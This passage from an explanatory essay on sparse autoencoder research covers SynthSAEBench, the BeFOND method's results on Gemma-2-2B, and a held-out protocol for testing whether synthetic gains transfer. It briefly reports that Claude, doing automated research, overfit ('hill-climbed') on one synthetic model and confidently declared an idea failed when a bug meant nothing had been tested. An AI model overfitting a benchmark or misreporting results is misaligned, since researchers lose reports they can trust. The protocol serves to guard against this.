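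But chance cannot explain most of the gain. The standard deviation of F1 across seeds was below 0.005 in the published SynthSAEBench results. If Claude had trained 100 equally good SAEs with that much noise, the best would be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.013, above average, while the actual gain was 0.09. Noise could still account for small improvements, such as the one from the tilted loss.

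A second kind of overfitting is harder to rule out. Claude's changes may really improve recovery on SynthSAEBench-16k, but the improvement may depend on that model's particular overlap, firing rates and trees. Running more seeds would not reveal this, because every SAE would still train on the same synthetic model. Chanin suspects that Claude "hill-climbed a bit too much" on that model, and planned a set of synthetic models with different properties.

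Automated research can also discard good ideas. In one round, a bug meant that the experiment tested nothing, but Claude was confident that the idea didn't work until Chanin told it to check the code. Claude also tended to build on its first successes instead of trying something very different.

### A method that improved on both kinds of data

A later paper co-written by Chanin, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026), gives a more encouraging example. It introduces BeFOND, an SAE without an encoder. Each latent has a probability of being on, which BeFOND adjusts over repeated rounds (ten in the tests on a language model). In each round, a latent gains support from the activation and loses support for anything that overlapping latents already explain.

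This is called explaining away. If the grass is wet, either rain or a sprinkler could be the cause. Finding that the roof is also wet makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass is as wet as before. Bussmann's method uses a similar idea once, after training, while BeFOND uses it repeatedly, both during and after training.

BeFOND also changes how the decoder learns. Under plain gradient descent, a decoder direction learns at a speed proportional to how often its latent fires. With SynthSAEBench's 800-fold range of firing rates, the slowest direction takes at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. BeFOND rescales the updates to cancel this difference, and the paper proves that the cancellation is exact under simplified conditions. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, reduces the difference but does not remove it.

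On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of overlap tested and no dead latents. The paper then compares it with other designs on Gemma-2-2B, using up to 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens. The results at the largest width were:

| SAE | Training tokens | sae-probes accuracy, 1 latent | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
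| Best ordinary design for each metric | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

Standard deviations across three to five training seeds were at most 0.004 for BeFOND and the ordinary designs, so the differences are not noise. Both metrics also did well in Chanin's audit. BeFOND led on RAVEL at every width, but it led in probing only at large widths, and by less with five latents.

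The comparison has some weaknesses. Fifty million tokens may be too few for the ordinary designs, since the audit used 300 million to 1.5 billion. Gemma Scope had plenty of data but used different preprocessing. BeFOND also needs more computation per token. Its on-off latents suit SynthSAEBench particularly well, because most features there have nearly constant strength. Testing it on synthetic features with widely varying strengths would show how much this match helped.

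BeFOND, Matching Pursuit and the LISTA encoder all go beyond a single encoding step, yet they have had very different results:

| Method | Synthetic features | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | Good reconstruction, poor recovery | The same |
| LISTA encoder with $\eta = 0.3$ | Higher F1 | Seemed to break |
| Leave-one-out refinement | F1 of 0.989 | Not tested |
| BeFOND | Highest MCC | Better on RAVEL, and on probing at large widths |

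The synthetic scores therefore predicted the language-model result for BeFOND but not for the LISTA encoder. These cases are too few to estimate how often synthetic gains transfer, and published examples probably make transfer look more common than it is, because methods that work on both kinds of data are more likely to be published. BeFOND's success is also evidence that more powerful encoders don't necessarily overfit.

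### Unknown settings and non-linear features

The most common objection to synthetic benchmarks is that nobody knows which settings are realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and say their benchmark should complement tests on language models, not replace them. They also point out that when they varied correlation, firing rates, overlap and tree depth, Matryoshka SAEs still scored highest on F1 and MCC, and Matching Pursuit still scored highest on reconstruction.

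This reply is reasonable for large differences between designs. If a ranking holds across a wide range of settings, we don't need to know where a language model falls in that range. But their own tests had exceptions, such as the L1 SAE's lead on MCC when strengths varied widely. They also mostly changed one property at a time, so they could have missed combinations that reverse the ranking. And no range of settings covers what they call "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model.

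The second objection is that real features may not be directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SynthSAEBench is a best case because its features are linear by construction, yet no SAE design fully recovers them. They conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are linear.

That conclusion goes too far. The experiments show that SAEs have problems even when features are linear, but non-linear features in a language model could cause further, perhaps larger, problems. Like the lower-bound argument, the reply covers only failures. A design that recovers linear features better could still do worse on curves or surfaces.

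Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing this by building synthetic models under different assumptions about features and checking which ones make SAEs train as they do on language models. This works only if SAEs behave differently under different assumptions. The trade-off between precision and recall, for instance, would probably appear under all of them, so it wouldn't help tell them apart.

### A protocol for testing transfer

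The March experiment used one synthetic model both to develop the SAE and to score it. A safer procedure divides several synthetic models into two groups before any work begins. The researcher, or an AI system, can use the first group freely but sees no scores from the second until the design is final. One possible division is:

| Development models | Held-out models |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark with new random directions and trees | 256 dimensions |
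| Independent features with the same firing rates | Strongly correlated pairs |
| Less steeply falling firing rates | Deep trees with two children per parent |
| 1,536 dimensions | Log-normal strengths with a wide spread |

The test then has five steps:

1. Write down the main score and the smallest gain that would matter. For a comparison of decoder directions this could be MCC, and for a comparison of encoders, F1.
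2. Develop the design on the first group, and give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new design gets.
3. Remove each change in turn and keep only those that help on most of the development models.
4. Fix all settings, including any like $\eta$, and score both designs on the held-out models with at least three seeds. L0 should follow the number of active features by a rule chosen in advance.
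5. Train both designs on two language models, with three seeds at each of three values of L0, and score them with sae-probes and, where available, RAVEL.

A commenter on Chanin's post proposed a check like step 4 to see whether the best settings for one synthetic model also suit others. Bussmann suggested having a second Claude search, within reasonable limits, for settings that make the new method fail. The settings it finds could then be used as development models for the method's next version.

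*The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which sets research tasks for AI systems, has similar safeguards in its SAE task. Improvements must appear on held-out data and in two families of language models. But the main target is the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE with wrong directions beat the correct one on that trade-off in the earlier test with correlated features. Held-out data does not solve this problem, because the measure itself can favor the wrong SAE.

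With eight synthetic models, two designs and three seeds, the development and held-out scores require 48 training runs, or about 16 to 24 hours on one H100. The language-model step requires 36 runs of 300 million tokens each. At about three hours per run on a model like Gemma-2-2B, these take about 108 hours before scoring. Running the synthetic tests first therefore saves most of the GPU time when a design fails them.

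If the standard deviation of sae-probes across training seeds is 0.002, as it was for BeFOND at the largest width, three seeds can establish a difference of about 0.005. Smaller gains need more seeds. The pattern of results then suggests what to do next:

| Development models | Held-out models | Language models | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | No better | Not yet tested | The design depends on particular settings | Find the settings that matter |
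| Better | Better | Better | The gain transfers | Repeat on other layers and larger models |
| Better | Better | No better | The synthetic models lack something, or the metric misses the gain | Check which synthetic score improved |
| No better | No better | Better | The synthetic models lack the relevant structure, or the metric rewards something else | Compare with a partly random SAE |

In the third case, the researcher should look at MCC and F1 separately. If only F1 improved, sparse probing is a poor test because it learns a new threshold for every latent. A fairer test would use labeled concepts, such as the first letter of a token, and measure the precision and recall of each latent's firings without a probe.
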